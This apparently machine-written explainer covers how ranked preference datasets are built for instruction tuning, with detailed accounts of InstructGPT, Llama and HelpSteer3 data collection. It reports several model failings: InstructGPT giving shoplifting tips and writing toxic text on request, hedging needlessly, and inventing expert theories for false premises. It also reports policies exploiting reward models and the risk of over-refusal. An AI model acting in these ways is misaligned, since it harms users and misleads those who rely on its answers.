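# Ranked-output preference datasets in instruction tuning: how they are built and how labellers' rankings shape model behaviour

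## What a ranked-output dataset is and what instruction tuning does with it

A ranked-output preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with several responses from a language model, called outputs, that people have ranked from best to worst. A prompt is the text that the model responds to. The people who rank the outputs, called labellers, are often contractors whom the developer hires through a data company. They follow labelling guidance, written instructions on what to reward, what to penalise and how to weigh them against each other. Developers then use the rankings to change the model's parameters so that it produces more outputs like those near the top and fewer like those near the bottom.

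This is part of instruction tuning, which turns a model that continues text into one that does what a user asks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, uses the term more narrowly, for only the opening stage, in which the model imitates example answers. The wider sense is more useful here because rankings come in after that stage.

### What a base model does with an instruction

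Instruction tuning starts from a base model, which a developer has trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). That objective does not reward the model for doing what the text asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) partly attributes the untruthful and toxic outputs of GPT-3, the base model OpenAI offered to paying customers from 2020, to its being trained to predict the next word rather than to safely do the task the user wanted.

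In an example from OpenAI, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It responded with a list of further requests: explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, explain the theory of relativity, explain the big bang. The list is a reasonable continuation of the prompt, because a line that reads like an exercise often appears on a page of exercises. Fortune (2022) also described GPT-3 continuing prompts in this way.

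Larger base models also keep generating text past the answer. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much later model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

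The base model has at least some ability to answer questions, but it does so unreliably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's tuned model InstructGPT, includes an example in which GPT-3 responds to a question about a piece of code by listing four multiple-choice options without answering. GPT-3 does answer that question about half the time, and a user can improve the odds by wording the prompt carefully or including worked examples. OpenAI described its tuning as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do, and noted that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. Lambert thinks this description fits light tuning but fits recent frontier models less well, because their developers now spend far more computation on the later stages of training.

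### From demonstrations to a tuned policy

The standard recipe begins with labellers writing demonstrations, which are the responses they think the model should give to a set of prompts. The developer then trains the base model on these prompt-response pairs, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After SFT, the model tends to answer instructions, but its answers vary considerably in quality.

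Next come the rankings. The developer takes a fresh set of prompts, has the model generate several outputs for each, and asks a labeller to order them, with ties where the guidance allows. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine outputs at a time. Any ranking breaks down into comparisons, single pairs with the preferred output marked, and a ranking of K outputs without ties contains K(K−1)/2 of them: six for four outputs, 36 for nine. The labeller who ranks nine outputs reads nine texts, where 36 separate pairs would take 72 readings. (The 36 overlap heavily, so they are worth less than 36 unrelated comparisons.)

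The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and one output and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give the higher number to the output that labellers preferred. The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in the last stage, requires a score for every attempt, and labellers are too slow to supply that many.

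In the last stage, the developer tunes the SFT model itself, now called the policy. The policy generates outputs for more prompts, which need no human labels. The reward model scores these outputs, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the reward model only estimates how labellers would judge an output, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the SFT model. Without it, the policy can learn to produce poor outputs that still score well. The developer can then collect new rankings of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A later family of methods, which includes direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but needs the same kind of data.

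Before the method was applied to language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to continuing text in a given style and to summarising. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the full sequence of initial supervised training, human comparisons, reward model and policy tuning to summarise Reddit posts. InstructGPT then extended the method from single tasks to the mixed requests of OpenAI's customers.

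### One record

The record below is invented. Its prompt, outputs and ranking have the same form as the data Ouyang and colleagues collected. A developer needs the last two rows to trace an odd ranking back to its cause.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. |
| Output A | In 1969 three astronauts flew to the Moon in a huge rocket. Two of them climbed down a ladder, walked about in puffy white suits and picked up some rocks. Then all three flew home. |
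| Output B | Some astronauts rode a big rocket to the Moon and put up a flag. The trip only took one hour! |
| Output C | Explain how rockets work to a six-year-old in a few sentences. |
| Output D | On 20 July 1969 the Apollo 11 lunar module completed a powered descent to the Sea of Tranquillity. |
| Ranking | A, B, D, C (best to worst) |
| Labeller | 17 |
| Guidance version | 3 (helpfulness comes before truthfulness) |

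This ranking gives six comparisons: A over B, A over D, A over C, B over D, B over C, and D over C. A different labeller would probably agree with all of them except B over D. B suits a child but gets the length of the journey wrong (it took days), while D is accurate but too hard for a six-year-old to follow. Helpfulness and truthfulness are criteria, meaning qualities that labellers judge under the guidance, and here they lead to opposite rankings. Labeller 17 put B higher because version 3 of the guidance ranks helpfulness first. If the guidance had ranked truthfulness first, the same labeller might well have put D higher.

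Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, and they amended the instructions during the project. If a dataset doesn't record the version of the instructions used, someone who finds B ranked above D in one record and D above B in a similar one cannot tell whether the instructions changed or a labeller was careless. Recording a labeller number also helps to identify differences between people, but it helps less when only one person labels each item, as happened with most of the InstructGPT comparisons for reasons of cost.

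### Why developers ask for rankings as well as demonstrations

The usual reason for collecting rankings as well as demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate, is that judging is easier than writing. Most people can recognise a good explanation of the moon landing faster than they can write one, and they can recognise some things they couldn't produce at all. Christiano and colleagues built their method around this. One of their simulated robots learned a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, and no labeller had to work out how to move its joints. Labellers took three to five seconds on average to make each choice.

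That figure should not be applied to text. The clips lasted one or two seconds, whereas a labeller ranking four long answers on contract law has to read them all and, to rank them well, check them. Judging keeps its advantage over writing when a reader can assess quality from the text alone, but the advantage shrinks when quality depends on facts the labeller doesn't know, and a fluent wrong answer may then rank above a correct one. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to make.

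Rankings also avoid the problem that labellers use rating scales differently. Suppose labeller 17 is generous and rates outputs A and B at 6 and 5 out of 7, while labeller 4 is strict and gives them 4 and 3. They agree that A is better, but a model trained on the raw scores would learn from labeller 17 that B deserves a 5 and from labeller 4 that A deserves a 4. Asking only for the order removes the difference in scales. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they preferred. Lambert reports that training on rankings is the common practice, with ratings often kept as extra information. Some interfaces ask how strongly the labeller prefers one output, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly reduced the answer to which output is better before training the reward model.

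A further reason, which may matter more than either of these, is that demonstrations contain only good behaviour. The developer can show the model a good explanation of the moon landing, but SFT has no way to mark output C as a mistake. A ranking can do this, and it also marks B's invented journey time as worse than A's accurate account. Because the model generated these texts itself, the ranking corrects errors the model is inclined to make. Lambert writes that SFT pushes the model, token by token, towards one particular text, while RLHF works on whole responses and includes information about which kinds to avoid. He considers it settled that RLHF and related methods improve models in ways SFT alone does not, though many companies doubted this for a time in 2023.

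### What the order leaves out

A ranking records which outputs are better than others, but not whether any of them is good. If output A were removed from the record, B would rank first even though it contains a falsehood. The reward model would then learn to prefer B, which is correct only relative to the remaining outputs. Lambert makes the same point about the "chosen" output in preference data. It was preferred to the alternatives shown, but all of the outputs may have been wrong. A model can still learn from a choice between two wrong answers, as long as nobody treats the preferred one as an example of a good answer.

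Comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on a reward model's scale, because adding ten points to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore took a reference point from the labellers' demonstrations, shifting the scores until the demonstrations averaged zero. They also collected a 1–7 rating of overall quality and yes/no judgements, such as whether an output had failed to follow the instruction. Fields like these can flag a prompt on which every output was poor.

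Rankings also leave out how much better one answer is than another. A change to the policy might improve its answers to children's questions and worsen its answers to medical ones. Rankings can show the direction of each effect, but whether the change is worth making depends on their sizes. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show that learning from rankings alone can fail to reach a solution close to the best, even in an idealised setting with unlimited rankings, no labelling errors and fresh data throughout training. They argue that this mainly hinders the learning of robust strategies, which include most reasoning behaviours, such as backtracking from a false start. In their view, this is why RLHF has done better at instruction tuning and safety training than at eliciting reasoning. The limit still applies to instruction tuning, but it has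 not so far been severe there.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

The claim that labellers' rankings are the bottleneck of instruction tuning can mean three quite different things.

Rankings can be scarce and costly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says large, high-quality preference datasets can be expensive and slow to collect. Lambert counts a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, among the smaller ones, and says that much of the early data may have to be thrown out. Many newcomers avoid the expense by using judgements from AI models. But how scarce rankings are depends on the buyer. Ouyang and colleagues considered the cost of their data and training runs modest compared with the cost of pretraining GPT-3.

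It can also mean that the quality of the rankings limits what tuning can achieve. If labellers miss factual errors, the reward model trained on their rankings will miss them too, and more computation in the last stage will not fix this. The result from Zhao and colleagues is a more basic limit, because it comes from the form of the data and would remain even if every labeller were perfect.

The remaining sense concerns content, because the rankings determine what the model is tuned towards. OpenAI described InstructGPT's behaviour as aligned with the preferences of its labellers and of the researchers who guided them, with some influence from its customers. On this reading, the important fact about outputs B and D in the example record is that somebody had decided helpfulness came first, not what it cost to rank them or whether the labeller took care.

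Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A half-million-dollar contract shows that rankings are expensive, but not whether better ones would improve the model. Zhao and colleagues assume that rankings are not scarce, and their cap still holds. A developer who rewrites the guidance so that D beats B changes the target of the tuning without raising the cost per ranking or affecting how carefully the labellers work. A developer who replaces the labellers with an AI judge may solve the supply problem, but still has to decide whether the judge should prefer B or D.

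## The InstructGPT dataset and what it showed

InstructGPT is a good place to start testing these claims because Ouyang and colleagues describe the prompts, labellers and labelling task in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct most of the dataset's outline.

### Where the prompts came from

The project began with a shortage of instructions. Customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain requests, so labellers had to write the first prompts themselves. Some of these were arbitrary tasks, and some paired an instruction with several worked examples. Others followed uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. (A separate labeller first reduced those applications to vague tasks, to protect the applicants.)

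OpenAI tuned a first model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in early 2021. Customers then typed instructions into it on the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and these instructions became the main source of prompts. Whenever customers switched to one of the new models, OpenAI notified them that it might train later models on what they typed. The researchers used no data from products that customers had built on the models.

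Labellers' and customers' prompts went into the stages of training in very different proportions:

| Training stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Policy tuning, without human labels | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote 11% of the prompts behind the demonstrations and 80% of those behind the rankings. (The labellers' share of the demonstrations is somewhat inflated, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by varying its worked examples.) Training therefore used real requests mainly from the ranking stage onwards, and a gain at that stage could come partly from more realistic prompts.

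The researchers kept at most about 200 prompts per user (or per organisation, according to the appendix). They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and filtered personal information out of the training set. They split the data by user, so nobody who supplied training prompts also supplied validation or test prompts. Otherwise, a customer who sent the same request every day with small changes would have put near copies in both the training and test sets, inflating the test scores. Customers supplied an average of 5.35 of the reward model's training prompts each, which works out at around 5,000 customers.

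The labellers classified 45.6% of the customers' prompts as requests to generate a piece of writing. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summarising 4.2%. Classification accounted for 3.5%, questions about a supplied text for 2.6% and extracting information for 1.9%, and the remaining 3.5% fitted none of these categories. Half of the ranked training prompts had 64 tokens or fewer, and about a quarter set an explicit constraint, such as a limit on length. An automatic classifier identified 96% of the dataset as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or higher.

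Most of these requests have no single correct answer. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. The only practical way to compare two such stories is to ask somebody which is better.

### The labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Because some customers' prompts touched on sensitive subjects, the researchers wanted people who would notice harmful content and be alert to the preferences of different groups.

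The researchers screened candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, and ranked several outputs for a prompt, and the researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This list was a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which OpenAI could not legally do. The researchers looked for 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and an average mark of 6 for the written responses, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective.

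This screening made candidates who often disagreed with OpenAI's researchers less likely to be hired, so the labellers' preferences were not independent of the researchers' own. After being hired, the labellers received training, and the researchers answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Some of the guidance behind the rankings was therefore in chat messages rather than in the written instructions.

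Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. All 19 found the instructions clear, and 17 said the pay was fair, though Ouyang and colleagues did not disclose the wage. Fewer than half of the team answered, and people who disliked the work may have been less inclined to, so the survey gives only a rough picture.

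### What a labeller did with one prompt

The labeller first rated each output on its own out of 7 and answered the yes/no questions about it. These questions covered problems including failure to follow the instruction, made-up facts, harmful advice and denigration of protected groups. The researchers dropped an earlier question about whether an output was potentially harmful because labellers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

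The labeller then ranked the four to nine outputs, and the interface encouraged ties between outputs that seemed equally good. Most outputs came from models tuned with SFT alone, and some came from models already tuned with RLHF. Labellers saw the prompt but not the setting it came from, so they had to infer what the user wanted. They could skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear.

Ouyang and colleagues don't report the total number of comparisons, but the possible range can be calculated from the 33,207 training prompts. Ranking four outputs would give six comparisons per prompt, or about 0.2 million in total. Ranking nine would give 36 per prompt, or about 1.2 million. The researchers describe the number of comparisons as an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts, which would fit about five outputs per prompt and some 330,000 comparisons. They dropped ties before training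 the reward model, which would lower any of these figures.

A small group of people produced this dataset. If 40 contractors shared the training and validation prompts evenly, each ranked the outputs for nearly 1,300 prompts, so each person's habits affected 2.5% of the data.

### One priority for training and another for testing

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They said the evaluation priorities were the ones they really cared about. They did not use them for training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they hadn't settled how to do this. A request that is fine in one application may be dangerous in another, so developers might need to adjust what the model refuses. A model that learns to refuse may also start refusing innocent requests.

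The paper's appendix prints an excerpt from the evaluation guidance, but the paper does not print the guidance that labellers used for the training data. According to the excerpt, labellers should usually rank the more truthful and harmless output higher. The exception is when the other output is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and answers a request outside high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and lending. In borderline cases, labellers should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

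In the moon-landing record in the previous section, labeller 17 ranked the child-friendly output B above the accurate but difficult D because helpfulness came first. Under the evaluation guidance, D should probably rank higher, because B's journey time of one hour is plainly false. But a labeller could argue that B is much more helpful and that its one wrong number is a slight error with no serious consequences, so two careful people could apply the same guidance and disagree.

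Putting helpfulness first in training seems to have affected how InstructGPT responds to harmful requests. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced more questions like it, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such answers to this priority, and they call the models' tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps their greatest limitation. Their explanation is reasonable, but they chose the prompt to illustrate the problem and had no model trained with harmlessness first for comparison.

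Because the priorities changed, labellers judged the models by a different standard from the one used in tuning, so good marks can't come simply from matching the training guidance. But the results don't show how a model tuned to put truthfulness first would have done.

### How often labellers preferred InstructGPT

The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. (Ranges here and below are 95% confidence intervals.) GPT-3 does better when the prompt begins with text that puts it into an instruction-following mode, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening, and the team kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this opening 71 ± 4%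 of the time.

Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger did, at least on their customers' requests. But tuning did not make the small model more truthful. It did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

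Customers had written the test prompts for InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results hardly changed, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

None of these figures separates the effect of the rankings from that of the demonstrations. The closest comparison is between InstructGPT and the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4 ± 2% of the time, so the later training stages clearly helped. But those stages also added tens of thousands of customer prompts, whereas the SFT model had seen only 1,430. The study includes no model trained on demonstrations for those added prompts, and such a model might have closed part of the gap without any rankings.

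### The comparison with FLAN and T0

The researchers also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Each model was tuned on about a million examples, compared with roughly 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 ranked prompts for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 did when its prompt had a good opening.

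Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why InstructGPT did better than models fine-tuned on public collections such as FLAN. Public collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. It is also difficult to make a public collection as varied as the requests of real users. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, since the reward model's scores for the FLAN model levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

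The SFT model, which was trained without rankings, also beat FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred FLAN to the SFT model only 29.8 ± 2% of the time, and T0 only 26.8 ± 2%. The SFT model was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, most of them for prompts that labellers had invented, while its rivals were trained on a million public examples. The test also favoured OpenAI's models, because its prompts came from the same source as much of their training data. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the choice of prompts and demonstrations matters, but much weaker evidence about the effect of rankings.

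### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On tasks where the output should use only the information in the prompt, such as summarising, labellers' yes/no answers showed that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, human judges found small but significant improvements for every InstructGPT model except the smallest.

InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, including harmful ones, so its results on toxic language depended on the instruction. When the researchers asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When they asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic, with an average score of 0.40 from an automatic toxicity detector against 0.285 for GPT-3.

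Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets of paired sentences that differ in a detail such as the pronoun for a mechanic. A model that assigns the same probability to both sentences has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lower figure means that it favours one of them more strongly. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 on Winogender and 0.410 on CrowS-Pairs, and InstructGPT scored 0.737 and 0.413. When the researchers told InstructGPT to be respectful, its scores fell to 0.696 and 0.243, which counts as more bias. The measure doesn't distinguish a preference for the stereotype from a preference against it, however, so the model may just have become more certain. One likely reason bias didn't fall is that the rankings contained little information about it. Flags for problems such as denigrating a protected group were too rare on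 customers' prompts for the researchers to tell the models apart.

The tuning also lowered scores on several standard tests. The researchers partly reversed the drop by mixing some of GPT-3's original next-token training into the last stage, and InstructGPT is the version trained with this mixture. The table gives results for the largest models, without worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, and each test has its own scale.

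| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without the mixture | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Training on rankings caused only part of this decline in performance. On DROP, most of the decline had already appeared in the SFT model, while on SQuADv2 and translation the larger decline came with RLHF.

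### How far the labellers agreed

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. To check whether the model had learned only that team's preferences, the researchers hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors. These held-out labellers took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team, and agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

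Surprisingly, the unscreened group agreed more, and Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why. The held-out labellers may have had easier comparisons, since they judged finished models that often differed widely in quality. If so, the two rates are not comparable and can't show whether the screening helped.

The researchers ran a similar check on the reward model. They divided the training labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the rankings of four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted the preferred output 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time for labellers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% for those in the held-out group. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another. The small drop suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences the team shared rather than individual quirks.

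Both checks drew on a narrow group of people, though. The group left out of the reward model's training had passed the same screening and worked under the same researchers, and the held-out labellers came from the same vendors. None of them had written the customers' prompts. The 85% figure is therefore the share of comparisons in which a contractor, judging from the prompt what a customer wanted, preferred InstructGPT. The customers might well have agreed, but the study's main measure does not include their opinions.

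Most comparisons had only one labeller, so although Ouyang and colleagues could estimate the average rate of disagreement, they could not tell for most prompts whether a second person would have ranked the outputs differently. They note that the average preference may be the wrong target where people disagree. For instance, if a text mainly affects a minority group, labellers from that group might deserve more weight.

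### Whose preferences these were

Ouyang and colleagues claim to have aligned the model only with the preferences of the labellers, researchers and customers who shaped the data, not with human values in general. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who were paid and worked under instruction. The researchers' preferences influenced the data through the guidance they wrote and the edge cases they decided.

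The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. Customers also don't always want what their users want. A company might like a chatbot that keeps people on its site for as long as possible, even if those people would rather leave sooner. Ouyang and colleagues don't argue that any of these groups was the right one to consult, and they consider it impossible to align one system with everybody's preferences. One option they suggest is to build models that different groups can adjust to their own values.

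Customers largely decided which requests the model was trained on. Labellers chose between the outputs, and the researchers decided what should count as better. The study does not measure how much each group contributed.

### Hedging, and the guidance that never varied

InstructGPT sometimes hedged when it should have answered. The researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that nobody could predict this accurately, listed factors such as the size and density of the ball, and only then suggested that the pumpkin might break. (The researchers thought it would probably explode.)

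Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labellers may have ranked hedged outputs higher even when the answer was clear, and the reward model would have passed this preference on to the policy.

This is plausible, but the researchers only suspect it. They did not count how often the model hedged, or report whether hedged outputs ranked higher in the training data. The paper also doesn't print the instruction about humility, so a reader can't tell whether it covered easy questions. The evaluation excerpt even discourages one kind of hedging. If a question rests on a false premise, the output should reject the premise rather than call the matter unclear.

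InstructGPT also had trouble with false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed some of them to experts. They suspected that the cause this time was the training prompts, because few of them contained a false premise. They thought that adversarial data collection, in which people deliberately look for prompts that make the model fail, could greatly reduce both problems.

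Testing the suspicion about hedging would have required two groups of labellers to rank the same outputs, one with the instruction about humility and one without it. Ouyang and colleagues could then have trained a reward model and a policy on each set of rankings and compared how often the policies hedged. A similar experiment could have shown how much putting helpfulness first contributed to the answer about shoplifting. They revised the guidance during the project but never varied it in this way, and they report no separate results for the different versions. They call for more study of how instructions affect the labels and the model. Other researchers could not look for an answer in the original rankings, because Ouyang and colleagues did not include their data or code with the paper.

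## Choosing the prompts, the outputs and the labellers

Before ranking begins, a developer has to choose the prompts, the outputs to compare and the labellers. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because labellers can rank only the outputs they are shown, and the reward model learns only from those rankings.

### Real, invented and synthetic prompts

The main argument for real user traffic is that it contains the requests people actually make, including vague and badly worded ones nobody would think to invent. Meta used such traffic to tune the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of these models. After the public launch in July 2024, users' conversations with each version supplied material for the next.

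Traffic also reflects what users think a model can do. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset for the chip company Nvidia, partly from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023. They suspect that ShareGPT's non-English prompts are fairly easy, because models at the time handled those languages poorly and users asked less of them.

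Meta had labellers write the prompts for Llama 2, a chat model released in 2023 (*Llama 2*, 2023). This avoids handling users' private messages and lets the developer request the kinds of prompt it needs. For safety work, for instance, Meta instructed its labellers to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which try to provoke a harmful answer. However, labellers don't need the answers to the questions they invent, so they may not ask what a person who did would ask.

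A language model can write prompts more cheaply than people can, and in whatever proportions the developer wants, but its prompts are likely to be more alike than people's. Wang and colleagues generated only part of the context. They kept users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with ones from other models, because they wanted no ChatGPT text in the dataset. A user's next message could then refer to something the new reply didn't contain. The researchers read about a hundred of these conversations and judged unnatural ones too rare to worry about.

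### Selecting from the pile

Raw traffic is repetitive and full of personal details. Nie and colleagues first used automatic checks to remove unsafe and identifying text, to keep it from labellers and out of training. They then converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped prompts whose numbers were close, and discarded many of the near copies. Matching words alone would have missed prompts that asked the same thing in different words.

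Finally, they adjusted the mixture so that at least 10% of the sample came from the first turn of a conversation, since a poor first reply may lose the user, and no single character accounted for more than 3%. They also tracked language, region, the user's purpose, conversation length and prompt difficulty, using reward model scores to measure difficulty. This kind of selection by category is called stratified sampling. Wang and colleagues used it too, selecting some prompts by programming language or natural language and others by topic and complexity.

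The developer has to decide whether the sample of prompts should match user traffic. If it does, most of the labelling budget goes to common requests, which the model may already handle well. As Llama 3 improved, Meta gave its labellers harder prompts in the areas where the model lagged, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Automatic filters for personal data miss things, so Wang and colleagues also told labellers to flag and skip any task that contained a real person's address, phone number or similar details, even if these appeared only in an earlier turn. (Famous and imaginary people were exempt.)

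### When a kind of prompt is missing

Wang and colleagues' labellers also skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, requests for unsafe content, and tasks that needed more than 2,000 words. They had good reasons to do so, but a reward model trained on the data gets no direct information about how to answer somebody who asks whether to see a doctor. The model will still score every answer, and users can't tell from the score that it is a guess based on other kinds of request.

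A gap like this can show up as uneven improvement. Wang and colleagues used their English-language reward model to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The tuned model's score on WildBench, a test made from real user requests, rose by about 10 points for coding and creative tasks but by only 4.3 for data analysis and mathematics. They suggest that the dataset contained too few such tasks. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding more and retraining.

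Including a topic in the dataset doesn't guarantee that the reward model learns to judge it well. On the programming questions in RM-Bench, a test of reward models, a model that Wang and colleagues trained only on programming comparisons scored 65.5%, while one trained only on science and engineering comparisons scored 68.5%. They attribute the weak result to having asked labellers to consider comments and coding style, whereas the test measured only whether the code was correct.

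A developer can look for gaps by testing on prompts from a second source. Before releasing the twelfth version of their model, Nie and colleagues found that the reward model preferred its outputs to the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from Meta's internal testers. In a live trial, this version barely changed how widely people used the product and reduced how much they used it by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had fitted the model too closely to the user traffic behind the reward model, and now treat such a divergence as a warning. (They were tuning for engagement, which is a different thing from the quality of an answer, but the check would work for either.)

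### Whose outputs to rank, and how many

Outputs can come from the policy itself or from other models. Using the policy's own outputs means that labellers correct mistakes it actually makes. Outside sources are usually easier to collect from and more varied, according to the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024).

Meta's researchers mostly ranked outputs from Llama 2's own chat models. To make each pair more varied, they took the two outputs for each prompt from different model variants and changed the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. They also added public comparisons of other models' outputs, and kept them because they saw no harm from doing so.

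Preferences about other models' outputs can help improve a model. Wang and colleagues collected outputs from 17 models, not including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with their English-language reward model raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. However, an AI judge produced these scores, and the study did not test a reward model trained on rankings of the tuned model's own outputs, which might have done better or worse.

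The number of outputs per prompt involves a trade-off between comparisons and variety. Suppose a labeller has time to read 36 outputs:

| Outputs per prompt | Prompts covered | Comparisons from full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 54 |
| 9 | 4 | 144 |

Meta chose pairs for Llama 2 mainly to cover as many different prompts as possible. With 36 outputs, pairs give 18 comparisons across 18 prompts, while rankings of nine give 144 comparisons across only four prompts. A compromise is to show labellers four outputs and ask only for the best, which takes less effort than a full ranking but gives three comparisons instead of six. For Llama 3, labellers sometimes edited the output they had chosen to improve it, which gave a ranking of three with the edited version at the top.

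### Pairs that are too close or too far apart

A reward model learns almost nothing from a comparison between two nearly identical outputs. If two explanations of the moon landing differ only in whether the astronauts wore "puffy" or "bulky" suits, a labeller still has to read both, and the choice is almost random. The Llama 2 researchers asked labellers how strongly they preferred the better output, then measured how often each of two reward models gave that output the higher score. Both rows below use helpfulness comparisons, and guessing would score 50%.

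| Reward model trained mainly on | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

On the closest pairs, even the helpfulness model did little better than chance. This was partly because labellers agreed with one another less on these pairs, so there was no stable preference to learn.

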